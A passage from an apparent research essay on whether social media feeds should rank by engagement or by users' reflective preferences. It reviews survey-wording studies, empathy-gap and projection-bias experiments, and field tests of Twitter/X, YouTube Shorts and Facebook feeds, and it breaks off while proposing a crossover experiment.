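Prior has some evidence that the lower answers were also more accurate. In a second survey, conducted online, people who named television as their main source of news reported watching more network news than others did, and this difference more than doubled when the question included a comparison. The improvement was still modest. If one person in ten watches each evening, the average is 0.7 days a week, but even with the most effective wording, people reported about 2 days on average. In the online survey, only the statement that few Americans watched had a clear effect overall, apparently because many people answered too quickly to take in the introduction.

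Barthel and colleagues tested smaller changes in two online surveys of about 1,000 people each:

- Adding examples of programmes reduced the share of people who said they got news from national network television at least five days a week from 35% to 28%. For public radio, the share fell from 15% to 10%, but for four other sources examples made no notable difference.
- When the question asked about "the past week", 26% of people said they had got no news from radio, compared with 10% when it asked about "a typical week".
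- Listing the possible answers from "never" up to "often" produced slightly lower reports overall, though the change was not significant for any single item.

They also found that "sometimes" could mean once a week to one person and three or more times to another, which is a reason to ask for a number of days.

These experiments concern how often people do things. There is less evidence on how to ask what people want, but it favours asking about a particular item close to the time of the decision. When Chen and colleagues replaced a member's guess about a film with summaries of her earlier guesses about other films, the summaries did not detectably improve the forecast. Asking members how sure they were helped little, and the surest were somewhat too optimistic. Netflix's experience suggests that surveys should tell people what effect their answers will have. Asking people to choose for an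 invented person, as Kim and colleagues did, may spare them embarrassment but leaves their own wants unclear.

The question "Would you like more educational videos?" prompts the gossip viewer to describe herself. A platform could instead show her the title of the explainer, ask how glad she expects to be tomorrow that she watched it, and ask her again the next day. This would test a forecast of her endorsement, whereas MovieLens tested a forecast of a rating. If she regularly overestimated how glad she would be about explainers but not about gossip, the platform could subtract the difference, which is the 0.25 in the calculation above. Her answer the next day might also reflect how she wants to see herself, and few people would reply. Even MovieLens members, who are film enthusiasts, left 98.8% of the prompts unanswered.

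## Whether a calm person can judge for a tired or tempted one

If a platform asks the gossip viewer on Sunday morning what she wants in her feed, it will still be using her answer on Tuesday night. She may answer honestly and still be wrong about Tuesday, because she is rested when she answers and will be tired by then. Opponents of reflective ranking argue that calm people are poor judges of what they will want when they are tired or tempted, and psychologists have found good evidence for this. Psychologists have also found that tired or tempted people misjudge what they will want when they are calm, which counts against learning from what people tap.

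### Errors in both directions

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, tried to explain why people often knowingly act against their own interests. His explanation centres on visceral states, such as hunger, fear, sexual arousal and fatigue, which strongly affect what people want but can come and go within minutes. A person in one of these states is "hot", and a calm person is "cold". The hot–cold empathy gap is the difficulty people have, when in one state, in predicting what they will want in the other.

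*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) describes an experiment by Loewenstein and two colleagues in which participants chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Some chose before trying the quiz, and others chose afterwards, when it had made them curious. Those who chose beforehand were much more likely to take the chocolate, apparently because they underestimated how much they would want the answers. Clickbait headlines exploit the same curiosity, so a viewer who resolves at breakfast to ignore them may underestimate how hard that will be.

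People in hot states also misjudge what they will want once they are calm. Hungry diners order more than they can eat, and hungry shoppers buy food they later wish they hadn't. Read and van Leeuwen suspect that these errors are rarer, because people spend little time in hot states and seldom make plans then. Engagement ranking probably makes them more common. When a viewer taps a clip in a hot state, the platform uses the tap to decide what to show her tomorrow, so she is unintentionally choosing for a calmer self.

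### A formula for the gap

People usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far they will change. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, express this as a weighted average:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

If α is 0, the person predicts her future tastes correctly. If α is 1, she assumes they will be the same as her present ones.

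Suppose that a comedy is worth 8 to someone when she is tired and a documentary is worth 4, and that when she is rested the values are the other way round. With α at 0.6, she predicts as follows:

| | Comedy | Documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Actual value when tired | 8 | 4 |
| Actual value when rested | 4 | 8 |
| Rested person's prediction for a tired evening | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Tired person's prediction for a rested morning | 6.4 | 5.6 |

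When a viewer is rested, she queues a documentary for an evening when she will be tired, and gets 4 instead of 8. She makes an equally large mistake when she is tired and saves a comedy for a morning when she will be rested.

In this example she chooses wrongly only if α is above 0.5, and it may not usually be that high. Loewenstein and colleagues report another version of the experiment with coffee mugs, in which owners wanted $6.37 on average and people without a mug would pay $1.85. The owners guessed that the others would pay $3.93, and the others guessed that the owners would want $4.39. Each group's guess was too close to its own valuation. These guesses correspond to an α of about 0.45, though people were predicting what others would do, not their own later preferences. With that value, the rested person would predict 6.2 for the comedy and 5.8 for the documentary, and would choose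 correctly.

But someone who likes documentaries more when rested can make the mistake with a smaller α. If the documentary were worth 12 to her when rested, she would make it whenever α was above a third. So the people who most love documentaries when rested are the most likely to plan too many for evenings when they will be tired.

Projection bias also affects settings that last. Loewenstein and colleagues show that if people have many chances to buy something and can't easily undo the purchase, they will buy too much on average, because one day of unusual enthusiasm is enough to make them buy. Muting a topic may work in the same way. Suppose that muting gossip makes a viewer worse off by 1 unit on an average day, but feels like a gain of 3 on the morning after a long night of gossip. Over thirty days the mute would leave her 30 units worse off. On that morning, with α at 0.4, she predicts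 30 × (0.6 × −1 + 0.4 × 3), a gain of 18, so she mutes gossip. She isn't calm when she does this, since remorse is also an emotion. A platform that treated the mute as her considered view could be relying on a choice she made out of remorse on one unusual morning.

### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen tested both directions of the gap with 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a free snack to be delivered a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry. They made this choice at one of the same two times of day. The options were apples, bananas, crisps, a salty nut snack, Mars bars and Snickers bars. A week later, the researchers returned, pretended to have no record of the choices, and let people take whatever they wanted. The figures in the last column are calculated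 from the researchers' counts of how many people changed their minds.

| State when choosing in advance | State a week later | Chose an unhealthy snack in advance | Took an unhealthy snack on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | about 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | about 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | about 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | about 70% |

People allowed for their future hunger, but not enough. Among those who had just eaten, 56% chose an unhealthy snack for a hungry afternoon, compared with 26% for after lunch. But 78% of hungry people chose one for a hungry afternoon. Hungry people made the reverse mistake, and 42% of them chose an unhealthy snack for a time when they would be full. If we treat these percentages as utilities, which is a rough approximation, they imply an α between 0.3 and 0.4.

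The change of mind on the day was larger than either of these errors. About 70 of the 99 people who had asked for fruit took something else, while only about 5 of the 101 who had asked for an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. The empathy gap can't explain most of this. People who chose after lunch, for a snack they would also get after lunch, knew how full they would be, yet the share wanting an unhealthy snack rose from 26% to about 70% on the day. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the craving is because they are feeling it, but they demand self-control from their future selves that they don't demand now.

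Aspiration bias may also have contributed to these choices, because choosing an apple a week ahead requires no immediate sacrifice. The researchers inferred hunger from the time of day instead of measuring it, and people may want different snacks at different times for reasons other than hunger.

The difference between these cases matters a great deal for a platform. If the gossip viewer asks for explainers on Tuesday nights because she has forgotten what being tired is like, she would withdraw the request if she remembered. But if she knows how tired she will be and wants explainers anyway, she hasn't mispredicted anything, and a platform that "corrected" her forecast would be ignoring her request.

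### Films for tonight and films for later

*Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) describes a similar experiment, which compared people who chose several films at once with people who chose one at a time. The researchers classed films as "virtues", with small immediate costs and large delayed rewards, or "vices", with small immediate rewards and large delayed costs. They predicted that people who chose all their films at once would choose more virtues, because they would watch most of the films later, and the results confirmed the prediction.

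According to The Washington Times' *Spinach films* (2010), participants picked three films from 24, including lighter ones such as *Sleepless in Seattle* and more demanding ones such as *Schindler's List*. Most people put *Schindler's List* among their three, but most didn't choose to watch it first. A lowbrow film was the choice of 66% for that evening, 37% for the second date and 29% for the third. Accounts differ on whether the later dates were days or weeks away.

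Some of this difference may come from a taste for variety. *Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) reported earlier experiments in which people who chose several items together for later picked a more varied set than people who chose each item just before consuming it. Someone who has picked a romantic comedy for tonight might add a Holocaust drama for Wednesday partly because it is different. The researchers expected this too, and found a greater mix of virtues and vices when people chose everything at once. The snack experiment avoids this problem because each person chose only one snack.

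The labels are also less convincing for films than for food. A Mars bar can spoil a person's dinner and, eaten often, damage her health, but it is harder to identify a large delayed harm from watching *Sleepless in Seattle*.

### Four months of DVD rentals

In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) looked for the same pattern among paying customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Subscribers to its most popular plan paid a flat monthly fee, could have up to three films at home for as long as they liked, and kept an ordered list of films they wanted next. The study used records of 101,545 rentals by 4,474 subscribers between March and June 2006. Subscribers chose films for the future when they added to the list, and for the present when they picked a disc to watch.

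To compare these choices, the researchers had to decide which films people "want" to see and which they feel they "should" see. They defined "should" films as mainly having long-term benefits and "want" films as mainly having short-term ones. They labelled the films in several steps:

1. They paid 145 American volunteers, with an average age of 25, to rate films from 1 to 7 on each quality. Each volunteer rated 60 films.
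2. They subtracted each film's "want" rating from its "should" rating.
3. Quickflix stocked 500 of the rated films. For these, the researchers calculated how the score depended on genre, age, official classification and other recorded features, which together explained 44% of the variation.
4. They used the result to estimate a score for all 17,258 films in the Quickflix database.

Being a documentary raised a film's score by almost two points, and being a comedy lowered it by about 0.8. The highest score went to a 1942 documentary about the war in New Guinea, and the lowest to a violent science-fiction film called *The Story of Ricky*.

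Young American volunteers rated the films, and no subscriber did. An Australian subscriber who watched war documentaries for fun would therefore count as doing what she should, because the volunteers thought documentaries were good for the viewer. The volunteers also had a reason to guess what others would say, since the researchers paid a bonus to those whose ratings came closest to the average. The bonus probably didn't distort the scores much, because five research assistants who received a flat fee gave broadly similar ones. But the scores still measure a film's reputation rather than what it meant to the person renting it.

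The effects were small. Subscribers kept a film about 2% longer for each additional standard deviation in its "should" score. Milkman and colleagues estimate that the same person would keep the New Guinea documentary about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. When the researchers analysed features separately, they found that subscribers kept foreign films about 5% longer and returned comedies slightly sooner, but whether a film was a documentary made no significant difference.

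Milkman and colleagues also examined 11,964 pairs of films that a subscriber had rented one after the other. Subscribers returned the second film before the first in 12% of pairs. The rate was 13.3% when the first film had the higher "should" score and 11.3% when it had the lower one. The gap was 1.3 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences between subscribers and in the films' lengths. Many subscribers must have watched the first film before the second arrived, so the true effect is probably larger. In separate analyses of each subscriber, 55% showed the expected pattern and 45% showed the opposite.

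Someone might reasonably keep a serious film at home until she is in the mood for it. Milkman and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because subscribers delayed "should" films less as they gained experience, which suggests they were correcting a mistake. But experienced subscribers could also have become better at predicting their moods. The researchers asked 121 other people who said they had returned films out of order why they did so. About 65% said the "want" film was more appealing when the time came, 31% said they were saving the "should" film for the right mood, and 4% said they had liked the "should" film so much that they kept it longer.

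The DVD study supports the objection less than people often suppose. Subscribers returned films in the order they had listed them almost nine times out of ten, so their advance choices were a fairly good guide. The conflict might be greater on a feed, where the next clip is one swipe away, but these data can't show that.

### Which judgment is the mistake

Even a large and reliable change of mind wouldn't show which judgment was right. Economists commonly describe these changes in two ways, each of which supports a different judgment.

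Loewenstein and colleagues define a person's true utility by the state she is in when she consumes something. In their model, if a rested viewer queues a documentary for Tuesday night and is too tired to want it when the time comes, her tired judgment is the correct one. This directly supports favouring momentary preferences, at least when only the evening is at stake. When later consequences matter, the model can support restraint, because projection bias also leads people to underestimate how strong a habit will become. A stressed student might start smoking, planning to quit at graduation, and then find that she can't.

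In models of present bias, people give extra weight to whatever comes immediately, and the choice they make in advance usually counts as the better one. Read and van Leeuwen give a numerical example that we can apply to films. Suppose a documentary is worth 25 to a viewer while she watches it and 200 later, a comedy is worth 100 at both times, and she counts anything in the future at half its value.

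- If she chooses for tonight, the documentary is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the comedy 100 + 50 = 150, so she picks the comedy.
- If she chooses for next week, she halves everything. The documentary is worth 112.5 and the comedy 100, so she picks the documentary.

If every moment counts equally, the documentary is better, by 225 to 200. But counting moments equally is a choice, and the reversal doesn't require it. The answer also depends on the later value of 200, which is easier to defend for a degree course than for an evening's viewing. Read and his colleagues raised the same doubt at the end of their paper on films, asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want.

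Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999), in *Choice Bracketing*, give one general reason to favour the planner. People who consider many choices together can notice effects they miss when they consider each one alone. Each clip takes little time, so a viewer who chooses them one by one can miss that forty will take up her evening. Read and his colleagues accept that choosing one item at a time is sometimes better, and the bias towards variety is one way planning can go wrong.

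The empathy gap also casts doubt on an assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content, that the forward-looking system 2 correctly anticipates how long system 1 will stay. Suppose system 2 expects a moreishness of 0.5 when it is really 0.9. With the values used earlier, the viewer expects a benefit of 4 from her visit but ends up 4 worse off than if she had stayed away. Her decision to open the app would then be weak evidence that she endorses what happens next.

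### Regret at too much restraint

People sometimes regret holding back as well as indulging, so regret does not always give a reason to trust the planner. In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), the marketing researchers Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan argued that guilt about indulging fades fairly quickly, while the feeling of having missed out on pleasure grows. People therefore come to regret some of the times they chose work over pleasure, although they were satisfied with those choices soon afterwards. The researchers also found that students looking back on a winter break were more inclined to wish they had enjoyed themselves when more time had passed, and that alumni felt this about breaks decades earlier.

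This research gives some support to Cowen's defence of the impulsive self. It also means that a platform's measure of regret will depend on when it asks users. The next morning, guilt may be near its peak and the sense of having missed out may not have developed yet. A feed that minimised next-morning regret could seem too strict to its users years later.

People sometimes use a calm, early decision to make sure that they will indulge later. In related experiments, a substantial group of consumers chose a luxury as a reward over cash of equal or greater value, typically because they feared that they would spend the cash on necessities. They were more likely to do this when the reward was further in the future.

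But few people are likely to look back in old age and wish they had watched more gossip clips. The students wished for things more like travel and time with friends, and an evening on a feed can crowd those out as easily as work can. Regret at restraint is an argument against a life with too little pleasure, but Kivetz and Keinan did not study whether a feed supplies the kind of pleasure that people later miss.

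### Asking afterwards

Supporters of reflective ranking can reply that a platform doesn't need predictions, because it can ask people after they have watched something, when they know what the experience was like. YouTube does this with its star ratings.

Medical research shows how much experience can change people's judgments. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people without kidney disease guessed that life on dialysis would rate 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated it 0.56. In another study, researchers asked people waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life a year later. Those who got a transplant had overestimated it, and those who didn't had underestimated it. People seem to underestimate how well they adapt. If the gossip viewer is afraid of being bored without gossip, she may learn more from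 a month without it than from any amount of reflection beforehand.

But memory is also biased. Read and van Leeuwen point out that people partly reconstruct their past desires from their present ones. For example, people remember their earlier social attitudes as closer to their current views than they really were. The gossip viewer could therefore misjudge last night much as she misjudges tomorrow. Loewenstein and colleagues apply their formula only to predictions. If it also held for memories, a comedy that was worth 8 to her when she was tired would seem worth only 5.6 the next morning. The documentary she skipped would seem worth 6.4, so she would regret a choice that had been right for her.

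Memories have an advantage over predictions because people can check them against records. Read and van Leeuwen describe a man who believes he was once a liberal until he finds "vote Nixon" buttons in his desk drawer. A platform has a log of what the viewer watched and may have a rating that she gave at the time. If she gave a comedy four stars at eleven at night but at breakfast calls it a waste of time, the platform can at least detect that the two judgments conflict.

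Another option is to ask people while they are in the state in question. A platform could ask a tired viewer at ten in the evening what she would like to watch at ten the next evening. This should remove most of the empathy gap, since she could answer from how she feels. But the Amsterdam workers who chose after lunch what they would eat after lunch on a later day could do the same, and 23 of the 37 who asked for fruit took something else when the time came. A tired viewer may likewise ask for a comedy now and a documentary tomorrow, and give the same answer the next night.

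## What happened when recommenders followed stated or ideal preferences

Researchers have tested reflective ranking by building recommenders that follow people's stated or ideal preferences and seeing how people respond. They have done this with single articles, lists of tweets, and feeds that people used for days or weeks. Which recommender does best depends heavily on which reactions count as success.

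### One article for each of 6,488 people

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders for news articles. They first showed 898 people 52 posts linking to articles. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read each article and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. They also said how likely they were to read each one now and to save it for later.

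The researchers set aside ten of the articles as possible recommendations, chosen by how much people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed. For each of the ten, they trained one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones, using people's read-now and save-for-later answers about the other 42. The models were moderately accurate, and at least 55% of the time the article a model ranked first was among the person's own top three, compared with 30% for random guessing.

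In the main experiment, 6,488 new people answered the same two questions about the 42 articles. Each was then randomly assigned to receive the article they would actually want most, the one they would ideally want most, or a random one of the ten. Both tailored recommendations beat the random one on every measure. The researchers then compared the two tailored recommendations using only the 2,504 people for whom they differed. The recommender based on ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the one based on actual preferences was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal.

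Participants rated the recommendation and said whether they wanted to read the article. Everyone then read it, whatever they had said, and answered more questions. Most answers were on seven-point scales. The last column gives the ideal recommender's lead in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics assuming equal group sizes.

| Measure | Actual | Ideal | Lead of ideal |
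|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 | 0.25 |
| Would make me better off (before reading) | 3.37 | 4.06 | 0.36 |
| Company has my best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | 0.32 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | 0.10 |
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% | behind |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 | −0.18 |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Made me better off (after reading) | 3.20 | 3.91 | 0.37 |
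| Time well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | 0.20 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | 0.09 |

Khambatta and colleagues preregistered eleven predictions, and ten came true. They wrongly expected people who received the actual-preference article to be more likely to say they would read similar articles in future. Among people who had chosen to read their article, the two groups gave almost the same answer. Among those who had not, the ideal-preference group rated their likelihood of reading similar articles 0.27 points higher. This may mean that people can come to like something they would not have picked, but the difference between readers and non-readers was only just statistically significant, and the researchers had not predicted it.

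The choice also differed from an ordinary click because participants had to read either the recommended article or one drawn at random from the ten. Of those offered the article predicted to match their ideal preferences, 60% chose the random draw.

Making everyone read the article kept the comparison fair, but on a real platform people get nothing from articles they don't open. At the rates in the experiment, 100 recommendations would lead to 52 readings of actual-preference articles or 40 of ideal-preference ones. The ideal recommender would therefore do more good overall only if its articles did each reader more than 1.3 times as much good. A seven-point scale can't measure that ratio, because a rating of 4 doesn't mean twice the benefit of a 2.

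### People marking their own choices

Ratings of "better off" and "time well spent" rely on the same reflective judgment that chose the article. Someone who says she would ideally read about personal finance already approves of that article, and is likely to approve of it again afterwards. The ideal article led by 0.69 points on whether it would make people better off before they read anything, and by 0.71 points after they had read it. People may have foreseen the benefits accurately, or they may have judged the article by its subject both times. Asking a month later whether they had used the finance tips would have helped to separate these explanations.

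Clicks and enjoyment have the opposite bias. A person will probably click on and enjoy an article chosen because she wants to read it now, so higher scores on those measures are little evidence that the recommender should show it to her.

Willingness to pay and intended reuse are more neutral measures, since someone might pay for a service because it is fun or because it is good for her. The ideal recommender scored higher on both, but its lead was only about a quarter as large as on "better off". Participants were also only stating what they would do. Nobody paid the 35 cents a month that separated the groups, and there was no service to return to. In a pilot study, almost half of the participants said they would pay nothing. A person who overstates her interest in finance could just as easily overstate what she would pay for advice about it.

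The choice of articles may also have helped the ideal recommender. Khambatta and colleagues worked out what each recommender would have suggested to the people in the training study. Where the suggestions differed, the ideal recommender's article scored 4.4 points lower on actual preference but 14.8 points higher on ideal preference. If we treat actual preference as engagement and ideal preference as endorsement, the earlier formula favours that article when w exceeds about 0.23. With other articles, following people's ideals might mean giving up more of what they actually want.

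The training study also bears on the elitism charge. If the researchers had given everyone the single article with the highest average ideal rating, people would have rated it 65.1 on average, compared with 68.3 for articles chosen person by person. For actual preferences, the figures were 52.5 and 59.1. Either people's ideals were more alike than their actual wants, or the models were worse at telling one person's ideals from another's. Either way, a recommender that followed ideals could give most people similar worthy articles, even if no designer intended it.

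The two recommenders don't exactly match the two sides of the wider dispute. The "actual" one learned from what people said they wanted rather than from clicks on a real platform, and the "ideal" one followed ideal preferences, which can differ from reflective ones. Someone could ideally want the finance tips and still decide, on reflection, that she would rather have the scandal tonight. One article also can't show how people would feel after a month of finance tips.

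### Twitter's ranking compared with people's own follows

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and five co-authors audited the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all of these tweets in shuffled order and said what emotions each one expressed, what emotions it made them feel, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. They answered further questions about political tweets.

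The researchers compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a baseline of the most recent tweets from the accounts people followed. This let them tell whether people saw angry tweets because of the algorithm or because they followed angry accounts. The table shows how far the engagement ranking differed from the baseline, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
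| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Partisanship | not asked | 0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | not asked | 0.24 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling towards their own side | not asked | 0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | 0.06 | −0.18 |

The researchers registered these comparisons before collecting the data. They hypothesized that the engagement ranking would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test whether ranking changes keep people coming back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

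Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. The audit found that users valued the political tweets it selected less than those they would have seen without it. This supports critics of engagement ranking, but mainly on politics. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selections, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it systematically shows people things they reject.

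### A feed rebuilt from people's answers

The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences, in an exploratory analysis that they had not registered in advance. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if she wanted tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want them. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets and broke ties at random.

The rebuilt feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The rebuilt feed did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made readers feel about either side.

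In a variant, the researchers broke ties by putting tweets without hostility towards political opponents first. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores, so this rule can matter a lot. Suppose a reader wants eight of her twenty tweets, is indifferent to six and rejects the rest. Her ten-tweet feed will contain the eight she wants and two of the six she is indifferent to. Random tie-breaking might pick two hostile tweets, while the variant picks two civil ones if there are any. If she wants fourteen tweets, the rule decides which four to leave out. The variant greatly reduced hostile content and did not show people more tweets from their own side than the other two feeds did.

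The tie-break never ranks a tweet someone rejects above one she wants. But when she rates tweets equally, it orders them by the researchers' view of good public debate. A three-point scale produces many ties, so a finer scale would give the researchers less influence.

Nobody used either version of the rebuilt feed, so the audit can't show whether people would have enjoyed it or come back to it. The feed was bound to do well on stated preference because the researchers selected tweets by that measure. The pool of tweets was also very small, and about half of it came from Twitter's ranking. Readers might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more of those tweets.

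A tilt towards agreeable views can be consistent with reflective preferences. If a conservative says that she wants fewer tweets by liberals, a feed that leaves them out gives her what she asked for. The tilt is a fault when judged by what a democracy needs from its citizens. The fall in hostility is partly a benefit by the same standard.

### Feeds that people used

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) came closest to putting reflective preferences into a feed that people used. It is a browser extension for Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid. The extension simulates viewing behaviour in the background to steer YouTube's algorithm, and adds or removes some videos itself. While people scroll, it also asks whether particular videos fit their preferences and suggests new preferences.

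In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a version that had no prompts and relied more on users to adjust their own recommendations. With Compass, 49% of videos matched something people had asked to see more of, and these videos took up 59% of viewing time. In the other group, the figures were 20% and 21%. Compass users adjusted their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the other seven people made one adjustment in total, and one of them forgot that the system existed.

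The viewing times suggest that when people asked for more of something, they were willing to watch it. Compass did not significantly change how much people saw of what they wanted to avoid, the result that would matter most to the gossip viewer. Fifteen people from a university are also too few to support firm conclusions. Both groups could state preferences, so the trial did not compare reflective ranking with ordinary engagement ranking.

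Participants asked for the sitcom *Malcolm in the Middle*, the history of the Beatles, New York restaurants and Champions League football. These requests don't look like attempts to impress an educated designer, though most participants wrote about topics and few mentioned habits such as compulsive scrolling.

How people are asked about their preferences also affects how well a feed suits them. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had 400 people describe a feed they wanted on Bluesky. A language model then interviewed a random half of them, asking what the feed was for and raising cases they might have overlooked, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a humorous feed. After the interview, 48% preferred the new feed to the one built from their first description, 29% preferred the first and 23% were neutral. People who revised their descriptions using written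 instructions were split almost evenly. The result favours careful questioning, but participants judged samples of posts rather than using the feeds over time.

Meta tested its model for predicting survey answers on more than ten million users of Facebook's short-video feed. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Since survey ratings and engagement both improved, the test can't show which should take priority when they conflict.

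### Feeds that followed the researchers' values

Other recent experiments changed real feeds without asking users what they wanted. They still help to show which measures respond to ranking.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues observed 1,256 Americans on X for three days, then reordered their feeds for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. The researchers moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. Participants who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

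Participants also answered questions in the feed about their emotions. Those shown fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale. But when the researchers surveyed participants after the experiment about their emotions over the past week, they found no significant difference. A study with only the later survey would have missed an effect that people reported at the time.

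Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but their data don't rule one out. People shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, against 0.74% in their comparison group. Those shown more hostile posts reshared 1.07%, against 0.52% in theirs. Differences of that size would matter to a platform if a larger study confirmed them.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. For up to six months around the 2024 American election, participants saw either their ordinary feeds or one of five versions designed mainly to reduce political hostility. Taken together, the new versions reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes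 on X. The researchers found no effect on well-being.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. One of the versions mainly responsible added articles from 95 credible and politically varied news outlets, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. It reduced hostility more than the average version did, but did not measurably increase people's knowledge of the news, and their experience worsened by 0.068 standard deviations. Experts had good reasons to approve of the added articles, but users had not asked for them. The result is a reason for platforms to be cautious about treating credible news as what people want on reflection, but it is not evidence against following the preferences people state.

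In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their political opinions more conservative, but had no significant effect on well-being. Of those who switched, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

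People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable political change. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following the accounts that the algorithm led them to. The Twitter audit used follows as its baseline because deciding whom to follow looks like a considered choice. But if earlier rankings influence that choice, a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline.

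Experiments can also change the recommender itself. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social purpose. The recommender learned from people's behaviour during the campaign, and the platform was more engaging even after the campaign ended. A short test of reflective ranking could therefore give the wrong answer if the algorithm later learned from the behaviour the new ranking produced.

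### An experiment that either side could lose

Well-being seems a neutral measure because neither recommender is trained to predict it, but it barely responds to ranking. Even the four weeks without Facebook mentioned earlier raised it by only 0.09 standard deviations. If reordering a feed had a third of that effect, researchers would need about 17,000 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting it.

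According to its registration, *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media* will collect several measures from the same people. It will ask participants what content they want and how much they would pay to exclude certain kinds, such as posts about weight loss. It will then randomly assign them to short simulated feeds, record what they watch and measure their well-being. This would show how far the measures disagree, but a short simulation can't show which feed people would keep.

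A fairer test would let people use both kinds of feed and then choose between them, with real consequences. It could work as follows:

1. A platform builds two feeds from the same pool of items. One ranks by predicted engagement and the other by predicted endorsement, based on what people want in their feeds when they have thought about it, not on their ideals. Both keep learning throughout.
2. Everyone answers the same survey questions, although only one feed uses the answers. Otherwise the questions themselves might change how people browse, as the prompts in Compass were meant to.
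3. Each person uses one feed for three months and the other for the next three, in random order. The feeds have uninformative names, such as Blue and Green. At the changeover, the platform restores the list of accounts she followed at the start, so that the first feed doesn't shape the second.
4. For the following two months, the platform regularly asks her which feed she wants and gives her the one she picks. Some of these choices are for the session about to begin and others for the following week. They come at random times, including quiet mornings and late evenings.
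5. Sometimes it also asks for the smallest payment she would accept to use the other feed for a week. A computer then draws an amount at random. If the draw is at least as high as her answer, she receives that amount and switches. If it is lower, she keeps her feed.

The random draw gives her a reason to answer truthfully. Suppose she needs at least $2 to make up for the inconvenience of switching. If she asks for $5 and the computer draws $3, she misses a payment that would have left her $1 better off. If she asks for $1 and it draws $1.50, she has to switch for too little. Around 1,600 people in each of two groups would be enough to detect a difference as small as the one in Khambatta and colleagues' question about payment, and comparing each person's choices with her own earlier ones should reduce that number.

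None of the questions mentions enjoyment or being better off, so a person can choose a feed for whatever reason matters to her. But she is more likely to follow her plans when choosing for next week, much as the Amsterdam workers were more likely to pick fruit when choosing in advance, and more likely to act on impulse when choosing for the next ten minutes. The researchers should therefore report these choices separately and say beforehand what each result would mean.

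| Choice for next week, made when rested | Choice for right now, made when tired | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement feed | Endorsement feed | Strong support for reflective ranking |
| Engagement feed | Engagement feed | Strong support for engagement ranking |
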